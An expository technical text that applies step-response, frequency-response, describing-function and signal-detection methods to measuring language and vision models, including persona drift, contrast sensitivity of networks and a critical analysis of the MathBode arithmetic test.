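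Failures like these make an average reaction time hard to interpret. A model that either adapts at once or never adapts has an excellent average if only its successes count. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) therefore pairs reaction time with the success rate over all episodes in which the correct answer changed. It also measures staleness, the share of failed final answers that would have been right under the old goal. High staleness means the agent is still following the earlier instruction, while low staleness points to other errors.

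Removing an instruction can quickly change a model's behaviour, even if the conversation still contains many examples of the old behaviour. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), an agent's persona disappears from the system prompt while the earlier conversation remains. After an ordinary greeting, one agent treated "Paul" as a third party and denied that it could reach the user through Discord, a chat service. The remaining evidence of the persona did not influence the agent as strongly as the system prompt had. This falling step also happens outside the laboratory, because some agent programs accidentally lose their system prompt when they resume a session.

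Behaviour can also drift while the instruction stays the same. The first-order formula cannot describe this drift, because its output stays at the new level for as long as the input does. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which tests reminders on fixed and adaptive schedules, cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked three models instructed to be sarcastic or cold. All three moved back towards their usual style. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed sarcastic best, with its harm score falling by 0.21 and its negative emotion score by 0.08. The study compared each model with its own default conversation turn by turn, which accounts for any change in the default style as a conversation goes on. The gain in a step test therefore depends on when the experimenter measures it, and a test that ends after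 two turns overestimates the lasting effect.

Shortening the context does not necessarily undo drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long programming sessions in which the software occasionally compacts the history into a summary. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the persona score changed by an average of −0.03, within the 0.08 margin that counted as no change. The summary evidently keeps enough of the earlier conversation to sustain the drift. However, the models were reading another model's transcripts, so the result may not hold for drift that a model causes through its own replies.

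A reminder is a brief input intended to push the output back. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) had language models play customers with a fixed goal, and restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. At every turn, it measured the divergence $D_t$ between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. $D_t$ is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The reminders lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent across three models. In most cases the divergence dropped immediately, and in some it rose again later.

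Dongre and colleagues also fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next,

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t ,$$

and took a negative $b$ as evidence of a force that pulls the model back to an equilibrium at $D^*=-a/b$. Rearranged, the equation describes a first-order system, $D_{t+1}-D^*=(1+b)(D_t-D^*)$, in which a share $1+b$ of any deviation survives each turn. Without reminders, $b$ was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 itself and −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, so almost nothing survives.

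Pure noise gives the same result. If $D_t$ scatters around a constant average, with no connection between one turn and the next, the value after an unusually high one will probably be lower. The fit then gives $b=-1$ and explains half of the variance, and both of these fits explained 49 per cent. The data support the claim that divergence stays within limits, but they do not show a restoring force or a settling time.

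With reminders, the fit for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave $b=-2.44$. A deviation would change sign and grow by 44 per cent each turn, so the system would never settle at the reported equilibrium of 17.6. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated equilibrium rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, even though the average divergence in the customer task fell. To measure how quickly a reminder works and wears off, an experimenter would need to align many conversations at the turn of the reminder, average the readings for each turn, and compare them with conversations that continued without one.

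## Sinusoidal inputs and frequency response

A sinusoidal input tests one frequency at a time, whereas a step combines fast and slow changes. The experimenter varies the input sinusoidally, discards the first few cycles while the output settles, and compares the output wave with the input wave. Repeating this at many frequencies gives the frequency response.

The comparison is easy for a linear time-invariant system, because a sinusoidal input produces a sinusoidal output of the same frequency. The convolution formula gives the output as a sum of delayed copies of the input, each multiplied by a fixed number. Delaying or scaling a sinusoid does not change its frequency, and adding sinusoids of the same frequency gives another sinusoid of that frequency. Square waves lack this property, since delayed copies of a square wave add up to a staircase.

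The algebra is shortest with the complex exponential $e^{i\omega t}$, whose real part is $\cos\omega t$. With this input, the convolution formula gives

$$y(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}h(k)\,e^{i\omega(t-k)}=e^{i\omega t}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}h(k)\,e^{-i\omega k}=H(\omega)\,e^{i\omega t}.$$

The second sum does not contain $t$, so the system only multiplies the wave by $H(\omega)$, a complex number whose magnitude is the gain and whose angle is the phase. The phase is negative when the output lags the input.

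If the input to the earlier example $y(t)=0.6u(t-1)+0.3u(t-2)$ repeats the values 1, 0, −1, 0, the settled output repeats −0.3, 0.6, 0.3, −0.6. These are points on a wave of amplitude 0.67 that peaks 1.3 steps after the input. The formula gives the same result, with $H=-0.3-0.6i$, a gain of 0.67 and a phase of −117 degrees.

In a noisy recording, the peaks are hard to locate. For an input $A\cos\omega t$, the experimenter therefore uses all $N$ readings from a whole number of cycles and computes

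$$a=\frac{2}{N}\sum_t y(t)\cos\omega t,\qquad b=\frac{2}{N}\sum_t y(t)\sin\omega t .$$

The gain is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}/A$, and the lag is the angle whose cosine and sine are proportional to $a$ and $b$. Independent noise largely averages out. With 200 readings, the standard error of $a$ is a tenth of the standard deviation of a single reading.

### The first-order system and the Bode plot

A first-order system with gain $K$ and time constant $T$ obeys $T\,dy/dt+y=Ku$. Substituting $u=e^{i\omega t}$ and $y=He^{i\omega t}$ gives

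$$H(\omega)=\frac{K}{1+i\omega T},\qquad |H(\omega)|=\frac{K}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2T^2}},\qquad \text{lag}=\arctan(\omega T).$$

At the frequency $1/T$ the denominator is $1+i$, which has magnitude $\sqrt2$ and an angle of 45 degrees. The gain is therefore 0.707 of its low-frequency value, and the output lags by 45 degrees.

| Frequency | Gain relative to $K$ | In decibels | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1/T$ | 0.995 | −0.04 | 6° |
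| $1/T$ | 0.707 | −3 | 45° |
| $10/T$ | 0.100 | −20 | 84° |
| $100/T$ | 0.010 | −40 | 89° |

The decibel column is $20\log_{10}$ of the gain. Engineers plot the gain in decibels and the phase in degrees, both against frequency on a logarithmic scale, and call the pair a Bode plot. For a first-order system, the gain curve is flat at low frequencies, bends near $1/T$, and then falls by 20 decibels for every tenfold increase in frequency. The bandwidth is the frequency at which the gain has dropped to 0.707 of its low-frequency value. At that frequency, the output's power, which is proportional to the square of its height, is half its low-frequency value. A first-order system has a bandwidth of $1/T$, so a shorter time constant gives a wider bandwidth.

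A pure delay $L$ multiplies $H$ by $e^{-i\omega L}$, which leaves the gain unchanged and adds a lag of $\omega L$. In the conversation whose step response gave a time constant $T$ of 6 turns and a delay of 2, one cycle at $\omega = 1/T$ lasts $2\pi\times6$, or about 38 turns. The time constant contributes 45 degrees of lag and the delay 19, so the replies peak almost 7 turns after the input. Sweeps are a poor choice for long conversations because four cycles at this one frequency take about 150 turns, whereas the step response was nearly complete after 26. The transcript also grows throughout those 150 turns, which makes time invariance doubtful.

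Sinusoidal inputs are more practical when every prompt gets a fresh context, as in MathBode, a test of arithmetic in language models. A model tested this way is memoryless, so its response to $\cos\omega t$ is symmetric about each peak of the input. Apart from random variation, the phase can only be 0 or 180 degrees.

### What a nonlinear system does to a sinusoid

A linear time-invariant system cannot transfer power from one frequency to another, but a nonlinear system can. Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016), in *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, illustrate this with the device $y=u^3$ and the input $u=2\cos\omega t=e^{i\omega t}+e^{-i\omega t}$. Multiplying out the cube gives

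$$y=e^{3i\omega t}+3e^{i\omega t}+3e^{-i\omega t}+e^{-3i\omega t}=6\cos\omega t+2\cos3\omega t .$$

Each term takes $+\omega$ or $-\omega$ from each of the three factors. Three of the eight combinations add up to $+\omega$ and one adds up to $3\omega$, which explains the coefficients. The same counting gives the possible output frequencies when the input is a sum of several sinusoids (a multisine).

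The input has height 2 and the output at the same frequency has height 6, so the apparent gain is 3. For an input of height $A$ the apparent gain is $\tfrac34A^2$, which falls to 0.75 at a height of 1 and rises to 12 at a height of 4. A sweep at a constant height of 2 would show a gain of 3 and no lag at every frequency. A perfect amplifier would have the same Bode plot, so the plot doesn't reveal that the device is nonlinear. Repeating the sweep at another height or checking for output at $3\omega$ would reveal it.

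An experimenter can detect harmonics only by sending enough inputs per cycle. With four inputs per cycle, the experimenter sends 2, 0, −2, 0 and the device returns 8, 0, −8, 0. At these four moments, $\cos3\omega t$ and $\cos\omega t$ have the same values, so the third harmonic is indistinguishable from the fundamental. The apparent gain is 4, and the output looks free of distortion. Separating the third harmonic from the fundamental requires more than six inputs per cycle.

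Harmonics above the noise floor show that a system is not both linear and time-invariant. The absence of harmonics is weaker evidence that it is both, since a device may be almost linear for small inputs and strongly nonlinear for large ones. The output of some nonlinear systems does not repeat with the period of the input. Schoukens and colleagues describe an electronic circuit that imitates a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Circuits of this class can produce output at fractions of the input frequency, or chaotic output that never repeats. In either case, a single gain and phase have little meaning.

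### The describing function

Engineers often keep the idea of gain and let it depend on amplitude. The result is the describing function, which Zadeh used in 1956 to identify devices without memory. *Analyzing Oscillators using Describing Functions* (2017) gives the recipe. Feed in $A\sin\omega t$, expand the output into sinusoids, keep only the one at the input frequency, and divide it by the input:

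$$N(A)=\frac{Y(A)}{A}.$$

Here $Y(A)$ is a complex number that contains the height and phase of the part that was kept. For the cubing device, $N(A)=\tfrac34A^2$.

A more instructive case is a relay with a threshold, whose output is 0 while the input stays between $-X$ and $X$, and is $+1$ or $-1$ beyond that range. A model that can answer only "lower", "same" or "higher" might behave this way. Its describing function is zero for $A\le X$, and for larger waves

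$$N(A)=\frac{4}{\pi A}\sqrt{1-\frac{X^2}{A^2}} .$$

With $X=1$, the gain is 0 up to a height of 1, rises to 0.64 at 1.41, and falls to 0.25 at 5. An experimenter who tested only one height could report that the device ignores its input, follows it well, or follows it weakly, depending on the height. The formula has no phase because the relay is memoryless and treats positive and negative inputs alike. *An Approach for the Qualitative Graphical Representation of the Describing Function* (2026), which covers such relays, assumes both properties.

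The describing function discards every harmonic above the first. For the cubing device this omits a tenth of the output's power, but *Continuous reset element* (2021), a paper on a type of nonlinear controller, warns that this simplification can be significantly inaccurate. The usual extension keeps a separate ratio for each harmonic. *Loop-shaping for reset control systems* (2020) defines the $n$-th describing function $H_n$ as the complex ratio of the $n$-th output harmonic to the input. The cubing device then has $H_1=\tfrac34A^2$ and $H_3=\tfrac14A^2$. The squaring device, which showed no response in an ordinary sweep, has $H_1=0$ and $H_2=\tfrac12A$.

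Control engineers mainly use the describing function to predict whether a feedback loop will start to oscillate, and *Amplitude response and square wave describing functions* (2024) calls that method a heuristic. Newer definitions avoid the approximation. *Nonlinear Bandwidth and Bode Diagrams based on Scaled Relative Graphs* (2025) derives an exact gain, but that gain covers all amplitudes together unless the analyst restricts the inputs. *Frequency Response of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) defines a gain and a phase, and the gain matches the ordinary one when the system is linear. Measuring the first few harmonics at several amplitudes is a simpler way to test a network and requires no model of the network's internals.

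### Frequency across an image

Frequency can also run over space. Vision scientists test people with gratings, striped images whose brightness varies as

$$L(x)=L_0\bigl(1+C\cos2\pi fx\bigr),$$

where $L_0$ is the mean brightness, $C$ is the contrast and $f$ is the spatial frequency. They give $f$ in cycles per degree of visual angle, and one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The lowest contrast at which a person can see the stripes is the threshold, and its reciprocal is the sensitivity. Plotting sensitivity against frequency gives the contrast sensitivity function. In people it peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, according to Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*. They attribute the fall at high frequencies mainly to the optics of the eye, and the fall at low frequencies to inhibition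 between neighbouring cells.

Experimenters infer the gain from the threshold because they cannot measure the output of a person's visual system directly. Suppose stripes of contrast $C$ become visible when the internal response $|H(f)|\,C$ reaches a fixed level $r$. The threshold is then $r/|H(f)|$ and the sensitivity is $|H(f)|/r$, which is proportional to the gain. This holds only if the response is proportional to contrast up to the threshold and $r$ is the same at every frequency.

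In *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021) studied networks that take in an image and return one, so they could measure gain directly by dividing the contrast of the output by the contrast of the input. They used gratings of different contrasts, because a gain that changes with contrast reveals nonlinearity. Networks trained to remove the blur and noise of the eye developed human-like contrast sensitivity curves. For the best network, the root-mean-square difference from the human curves was 11 per cent of the maximum sensitivity. Deeper networks removed the blur and noise better, but their curves were less like human ones.

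Most vision networks return labels or lists of internal features, so experimenters had to choose how to measure their response to a grating. *Human perception in computer vision* (2017) used the average change in a network's internal values between a grey image and a grating. At low contrast, the response was strongest at middle frequencies. At high contrast, the response in the last layers was nearly the same at all frequencies, as it is when people view strong patterns. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some* (2019) describes a network trained to find gratings in noise. Its sensitivity was on average only 3 per cent below that of an ideal observer, the best detector mathematically possible. This result shows how well a network can learn the task, but it is little evidence of how a network trained on ordinary photographs responds to gratings.

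In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) studied 240 networks already trained for other purposes. They added a simple classifier to each network's features, trained it to pick the image with the higher contrast, and found human-like contrast sensitivity curves in many networks. Cai and colleagues object that the added classifier introduces its own bias. They compared 45 image encoders using only the angle between the features of a patterned image and those of a plain one. None followed the human detection curve, although some, such as DINOv2, were most sensitive at middle frequencies.

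Two practical details from that study apply to any test of this kind. Ordinary image files store only 256 levels of brightness, and the step between levels is often larger than the smallest change a person can see, so Cai and colleagues modified the encoders to accept fractional values. They also had to assume 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, because a network has no viewing distance. A different value would shift the whole curve along the frequency axis, so whether a network's peak matches the human one depends partly on this assumption.

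Sensitivity to a grating can also depend on the rest of the image. *JLD* (2026) applies gratings to an image encoder and reports that the gain is lower in textured regions, with a median correlation of −0.89 between gain and local contrast across 16 images. The responses to a grating and to its background therefore do not simply add, and a sensitivity curve measured on plain grey does not predict how strongly the encoder responds to the same grating on a photograph.

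### Asking a model whether it sees a pattern

A vision-language model can answer questions about an image, so an experimenter can test it without reading its internal features or adding a classifier. In *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) gave these models images of random noise filtered to a narrow band of spatial frequencies and asked whether the images contained a pattern. Each image measured 256 by 256 pixels and represented 4 by 4 degrees of visual angle. They tested each band at 160 contrast levels from 0 to 0.8. They worded the question in 25 ways, using ten nouns such as "pattern" and "structure", ten adjectives such as "visible" and "noticeable", and five word orders.

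The share of "yes" answers at each contrast gives a psychometric curve, which the study fits with a Weibull function,

$$P(C)=1-e^{-(C/\alpha)^\beta}.$$

The scale $\alpha$ sets the contrast at which the curve reaches 63 per cent, and the shape $\beta$ sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which half of the answers are "yes", so

$$C_{50}=\alpha\,(\ln2)^{1/\beta}.$$

With a scale of 0.1 and a shape of 2, the threshold is $0.1\times0.833=0.083$ and the sensitivity is 12. If the 160 levels are evenly spaced, they lie 0.005 apart, so the method cannot resolve sensitivities much above 200.

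No model matched the human curve in both shape and level. Qwen2.5VL-3B came close in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but correlation ignores overall level. The study singled out LLaVA-1.5-7B for its match in level, with a root-mean-square error of 109.8 in units of sensitivity. It is hard to call that a good match without knowing the error of a model that sees nothing. An earlier version of the study, which fitted a logistic curve instead of a Weibull, reported an error of 50.4 for the same model.

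That earlier version also contains inconsistent error figures for Qwen2.5VL-3B. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues report an error of 97.6 relative to the human curve when they average the curves for all 25 wordings, but an average error of 45.7 when they compare each wording's curve separately. An averaged curve cannot lie further from the human curve than the separate curves do on average, so the two errors must come from different data or different calculations. The correlations with the human curve also differ, at 0.85 for the averaged curve and −0.24 on average for the separate ones. That difference is possible because sensitivity is the reciprocal of the threshold, so a few wordings with tiny thresholds can dominate the averaged curve.

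Hernández-Cámara and colleagues then tested whether the curves predict a model's weak points. They took photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes, and either removed one band of spatial frequencies or added random noise confined to one band. They adjusted the strength so that the overall change to the pixels was the same for every band. InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B lost the most accuracy in the bands where their sensitivity peaked, and the more sensitive model lost more. They call the added noise adversarial, but it was random and not optimised to fool the model.

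The journal version, *Contrast sensitivity in multimodal large language models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2026), states that the curves predict performance on filtered and adversarial images. Two models from one family are weak evidence for this. If photographs carry most of their information about objects in the middle frequencies, every model will lose the most accuracy when those frequencies are removed, whatever its curve. A better test would compare two models whose curves peak at clearly different frequencies, because the largest loss should move with the peak if the claim is right. Equal changes to the pixels also damage the bands unequally. Photographs have far more power at low frequencies, so the same change removes a small part of a low band and a large part of a high one.

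Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that spatial frequency affects a network's behaviour in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. They blurred test images, which removes high frequencies, and measured whether a model and people made mistakes on the same images. Blurring raised one large model's agreement with people from 0.28 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The best blur roughly matched the human sensitivity curve for images shown briefly. This agrees with the earlier version of the contrast study, in which most models were more sensitive than people to fine detail.

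### When a model is ready to say yes

The Weibull curve is zero at zero contrast, so fitting it assumes that the model never reports a pattern in a blank image. If the model does, these false positives inflate its estimated sensitivity. The 50 per cent threshold has the same problem whichever curve is fitted, because a model biased towards "yes" reaches 50 per cent at a lower contrast.

Signal detection theory separates the two influences. It assumes that each image produces an amount of internal evidence, which varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 1, and that the observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. The average evidence is $d'$ higher for patterned images than for blank ones. With $H$ as the share of "yes" answers to patterned images, $F$ as the share to blank ones, and $z$ as the function that converts a share into standard deviations,

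$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr].$$

The sensitivity is $d'$ and the bias is $c$, which is negative for an observer who favours "yes". A model with $H=0.84$ and $F=0.50$ has $d'=1$ and $c=-0.5$. Another with $H=0.50$ and $F=0.16$ has the same $d'$ but $c=0.5$. Both answer 67 per cent of the questions correctly when half of the images are blank.

*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) plots three psychometric curves for an observer with constant eyesight and a false-alarm rate $F$ of 2.5, 10 or 40 per cent. The threshold is the contrast at which the hit rate $H$ is 50 per cent, where $z(H)=0$ and therefore $d'=-z(F)$. The table shows the resulting thresholds if $d'$ is proportional to contrast and reaches 1 at a contrast of 0.05.

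| "Yes" to blank images | $d'$ at the 50% point | Threshold contrast | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.96 | 0.098 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.064 | 16 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.013 | 79 |

The apparent sensitivity changes almost eightfold without any change in what the observer can see. At a false-alarm rate above 50 per cent, there would be no threshold.

This problem makes Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' correlations with human vision more trustworthy than their root-mean-square errors. At zero contrast, the images for all frequency bands are the same blank field, so for a given wording the false-alarm rate must be the same in every band. If $d'$ also grows with contrast in the same way in every band, bias multiplies the whole sensitivity curve by one factor, which changes its level but not its shape. The study's contrast levels start at zero, so the data already include the answers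 needed to estimate the false-alarm rate and place the threshold at $d'=1$.

Biases of this size occur in language models. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None of them labelled more than 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI with any prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked a random AI message as more likely to be AI than a random human one in 69 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt, so that model could partly tell the messages apart but was very reluctant to answer "AI". GPT-5.4-mini's ratings were correct in 20 to 34 per cent of such pairs. Bias shifts the answers to all messages alike, so it cannot explain a result below 50 per cent, and this model's evidence must have pointed the wrong way.

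In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a certain tool would be wise, for example a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a rule to score how much each action would help or harm, which gave them a graded input and a psychometric curve for each model. In most models, the share of "yes" answers jumped between slightly harmful and neutral actions and stayed flat on either side, more like a relay than a gradual rise.

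Most of the models answered "yes" less often than the rule justified. To find out why, Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favoured the action. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the shortfall came mainly from a bias towards the word "no". The other twelve still favoured the action too rarely after the researchers removed this bias. Asking a vision model both whether an image has a pattern and whether it is blank would provide the same check.

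When a model always gives the same answer, the proportion of "yes" answers is 0 or 1, where $z$ is infinite. To avoid this, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise individual animals, replaces $x/n$ with $(x+0.5)/(n+1)$, where $x$ is the number of "yes" answers out of $n$. Ten "yes" answers out of ten then count as 95 per cent. With so few answers, the correction limits how large $d'$ can be.

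### Forced choice

The traditional remedy for bias is to replace the yes/no question with a two-alternative forced choice, in which the observer sees one patterned image and one blank one and must say which has the pattern. A general tendency to report patterns then no longer helps. If the observer also has no preference for one position, the share of correct answers is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$. A $d'$ of 1 therefore gives 76 per cent.

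Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, ran tests of this type on multimodal models, including one that asked which of two noise patches had the higher contrast. They plotted the choices against the signed difference between the two options. When the options are equal, an unbiased observer chooses each one half the time, so the curve should cross 50 per cent at zero. Any shift of this midpoint is bias, and the curve's steepness measures sensitivity. A yes/no curve doesn't separate bias from sensitivity in this way, because we don't know in advance where an unbiased curve would cross 50 per cent.

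The shifts were sometimes large. When Qwen 2.5 7B compared two circles of equal size, the fitted curve implied that it would choose the lower one only about 12.5 per cent of the time. In a test on city populations, it favoured the first option so much that the second city had to be about 1.7 times as large for the model to be equally likely to choose either. For Gemma 4 12B, a similar bias in the circle task brought performance close to chance, and Kumaran and colleagues excluded that result. Forced choice reveals bias but does not remove it. An experimenter should show each pair in both orders, so that a preference for a position counts equally for and against each option.

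A person who sees the same faint pattern twice may answer differently, but a model without random sampling gives identical answers to identical images. Kumaran and colleagues therefore drew new noise for every trial while keeping the contrast difference fixed. The steepness of the resulting curve depends on both how much the images vary and the model's sensitivity to contrast, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both receive the same kind of images. Random sampling also affects the steepness because it makes answers to the same image vary. Jenkin, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Psychovisual Experimentation Using mLLMs as Observers*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare pairs of photographs for sharpness and noise, and found that its judgments of individual pairs were probabilistic.

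A forced-choice test needs more trials than a yes/no test, because a guess is right half of the time. *Are you sure?* (2020), a paper on human vision tests, puts the number at about twice as many. This matters less with a model, which does not get tired. A more serious drawback is that a forced-choice test with several alternatives cannot measure false alarms, as *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* (2024) points out in work on mice. To measure how often a model reports a pattern that is not there, an experimenter has to ask a yes/no question about blank images.

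Yes/no tests can also give thresholds free of bias if they include enough blank or nearly blank images. Lesmes and colleagues' method estimates the false-alarm rate together with the sensitivity and reports the contrast at which $d'=1$. In their simulations, about 25 trials gave a reasonably precise threshold. When they tested the same people with yes/no and forced-choice tasks, the average thresholds differed by less than about 12 per cent.

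## A sinusoidal test of arithmetic in language models

Arithmetic suits a sinusoidal test because the correct output is a known number, so the experimenter needs no threshold and no correction for a bias towards "yes". *MathBode* (Wang, 2025) uses arithmetic problems to draw Bode plots of language models. One number in each problem varies sinusoidally from prompt to prompt, and the test compares the wave in the model's answers with the wave in the exact answers.

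The problems come from five families: linear equations, ratios that level off, compound interest, pairs of equations with two unknowns, and similar triangles. One of the linear equations is $px+3=27$, with the exact answer $x=24/p$. The prompt that opens its series is "Solve for x: 4.0x + 3 = 27", followed by the word "FINAL" and a colon. Over a series of 64 prompts, the coefficient follows

$$p_t=p_0+A\sin\theta_t,\qquad \theta_t=\frac{2\pi kt}{64}+\varphi_0,\qquad t=0,1,\dots,63,$$

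where $k$ is the number of cycles and $\varphi_0$ is the start phase. For this equation $p_0$ is 4. At the smallest of three amplitudes, $p$ stays between 3.9 and 4.1 and the exact answer between 5.85 and 6.15. At the largest, $p$ ranges from 3.5 to 4.5.

Each series completes 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 cycles and starts at a phase of 0, 120 or 240 degrees. With three choices of constants and three amplitudes, this makes 8,640 prompts for the linear equations alone. Another 768 use a chirp, a wave whose frequency changes continuously. The models answered at temperature 0 with a limit of 1,028 tokens per reply.

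For each series, the analysis fits a sine, a cosine and a constant,

$$y_t\approx a\cos\theta_t+b\sin\theta_t+c,$$

once to the model's answers and once to the exact ones. The gain $G$ is the height of the model's wave, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, divided by the height of the exact wave. This is a gain relative to the correct output change, so a perfect model has $G=1$ even though $x$ moves by a different amount from $p$. The phase $\phi$ is the angle between the two waves, and a perfect model has $\phi=0$.

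Wang reports that the models showed "systematic low-pass behavior and growing phase lag", meaning that as the frequency rose, the gain fell and the answers lagged further behind the exact wave. The results also separated the strongest models from mid-tier ones. Wang argues that these patterns can't be seen from accuracy alone.

Two further measurements show how far the answers depart from a single sinusoid. They are the ratio of the second harmonic's height to the first's and the size of the residual after the fit. Both were largest for compound interest and pairs of equations. For similar triangles, the second harmonic was close to zero.

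Exact answers also contain a second harmonic, because most of these problems are not linear in the parameter. For $x=24/p$, its ratio to the fundamental is 1.3 per cent at the smallest amplitude and 6.3 per cent at the largest. For \$100 invested at about 8 per cent for six years, the ratio is 0.4 and 2 per cent, so a much higher ratio on that problem must come from the model's errors.

The reference is a symbolic solver, a program that works out each answer exactly. Its gain of 1 and phase of 0 are supposed to calibrate the instrument, but its answers in the released data are identical to the answers used as the truth, so no other result was possible. The comparison checks the fitting code but not whether the procedure can detect a lag. A solver built to answer the previous prompt would be a more informative test, since it should show a lag of 5.6 degrees at 1 cycle and 90 degrees at 16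 cycles.

### Why a model without memory cannot lag

Each entry in the released data gives the full text to send to the model, with one problem and none of the earlier ones. Every prompt therefore gets a fresh context, and the model is memoryless across prompts. Its output cannot lag behind a change from 3.95 to 4.05, because the prompt for 4.05 does not include the earlier problem.

Such a model can still give wrong answers. Suppose it is deterministic and answers $h(p)$ whenever the coefficient is $p$, where $h$ may be any function, however irregular. With a start phase of 0, the series passes through every value between the extremes once on the way up and once on the way down in each cycle. For every prompt $t$ there is a mirror prompt $t'=32/k-t$, counted around the cycle, for which

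$$\theta_{t'}=\pi-\theta_t,\qquad \sin\theta_{t'}=\sin\theta_t,\qquad \cos\theta_{t'}=-\cos\theta_t .$$

The number $32/k$ is a whole number at all five frequencies, so the mirror prompt always exists. The equal sines mean that both prompts contain the same coefficient and get the same answer. In the sum that determines the cosine part of the fit,

$$a=\frac{2}{64}\sum_{t=0}^{63}h(p_t)\cos\theta_t ,$$

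the two prompts then contribute equal and opposite amounts. A prompt at the very top or bottom of the wave is its own mirror image, but its cosine is zero. Hence $a=0$.

This leaves $b\sin\theta_t$, a wave that moves either with the input or exactly against it. The same argument applies to the exact answers, so for any choice of $h$, the phase between the two waves is 0 degrees if they move together and 180 degrees if they move in opposite directions. If $b$ is zero, the model's wave has no height and the phase is undefined.

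Start phases of 120 and 240 degrees break this symmetry because the sampled points no longer fall at mirrored positions within a series. Suppose a model solves $px+3=27$ correctly but rounds to one decimal place. With 16 cycles, the smallest amplitude and a start phase of 120 degrees, the coefficient repeats four values.

| Coefficient $p$ | Exact answer | Rounded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.087 | 5.873 | 5.9 |
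| 3.950 | 6.076 | 6.1 |
| 3.913 | 6.133 | 6.1 |
| 4.050 | 5.926 | 5.9 |

The exact answers peak near the third prompt, while the rounded answers plateau over the second and third. The fit peaks in the middle of this plateau, so the model appears to lead by 15 degrees, with a gain of 0.94. This apparent lead comes from rounding, which does not depend on time. A real lead would require information about the next prompt.

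If the same series starts at 240 degrees, the model appears to lag by 15 degrees. The points sampled from 240 degrees are mirror images of those sampled from 120 degrees at every frequency in the test. A deterministic memoryless model gives the same answers at the mirrored points, so $b$ is unchanged, $a$ changes sign, and any apparent lead from one start phase becomes an equal lag from the other.

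Comparing the two start phases tests the reported lag. A real delay would shift the wave in the same direction from both, whereas errors in a fixed function $h$ shift it in opposite directions and average out. If the analysis averages the absolute phase error, leads and lags both add to the total, and a growing mismatch may look like a growing lag. Errors in $h$ would not explain a lag of the same size and sign from both start phases, but a script that pairs answers with the wrong prompts could.

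Models at temperature 0 do not always give the same output for the same input, so measured phases may not follow these rules exactly. But independent random errors would shift the phase in either direction, so they would not produce a consistent lag.

### What changes when the frequency rises

Gain is less constrained than phase. It can vary with frequency even in a memoryless model, because changing the frequency changes which problems the model solves. With a start phase of 0, a one-cycle series contains 33 different coefficients, while series of 2, 4, 8 and 16 cycles contain 17, 9, 5 and 3. The 16-cycle series repeats 4.0, 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9, so its gain depends only on the answers to $4.1x+3=27$ and $3.9x+3=27$.

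The other start phases use 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 different coefficients, and the 120-degree and 240-degree series use the same ones. For one equation at one amplitude, the three one-cycle series therefore contain 97 different problems in 192 prompts, while the three sixteen-cycle series contain only seven in the same number of prompts. Repeating a problem sixteen times helps to measure random variation, but it adds no information about a deterministic model's arithmetic.

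The coefficients also differ in their number of decimal places. A typical prompt in the one-cycle series is to solve $4.009801714032956x+3=27$ for $x$, while the sixteen-cycle series with a start phase of 0 uses only coefficients with one decimal place. With this start phase, the share of such short coefficients doubles at each frequency, from 6 per cent at 1 cycle to 100 per cent at 16. If long decimals make division harder, accuracy should improve with frequency. That would work against the reported fall in gain in many cases, but it also means that a difference between frequencies may be due to how hard the numbers are to divide by.

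A single wrong answer can change the gain substantially. If one of the 64 answers is wrong by $E$, the coefficients $a$ and $b$ change by $\tfrac{E}{32}\cos\theta_t$ and $\tfrac{E}{32}\sin\theta_t$, so the fitted height can change by up to $E/32$. It changes by the full amount when the mistake is at the top or bottom of the wave, as long as the mistake does not push the fitted height through zero. At the smallest amplitude, the exact wave for $24/p$ has a height of only 0.15, so an error of 1.5 in one answer can change the gain by about 0.31.

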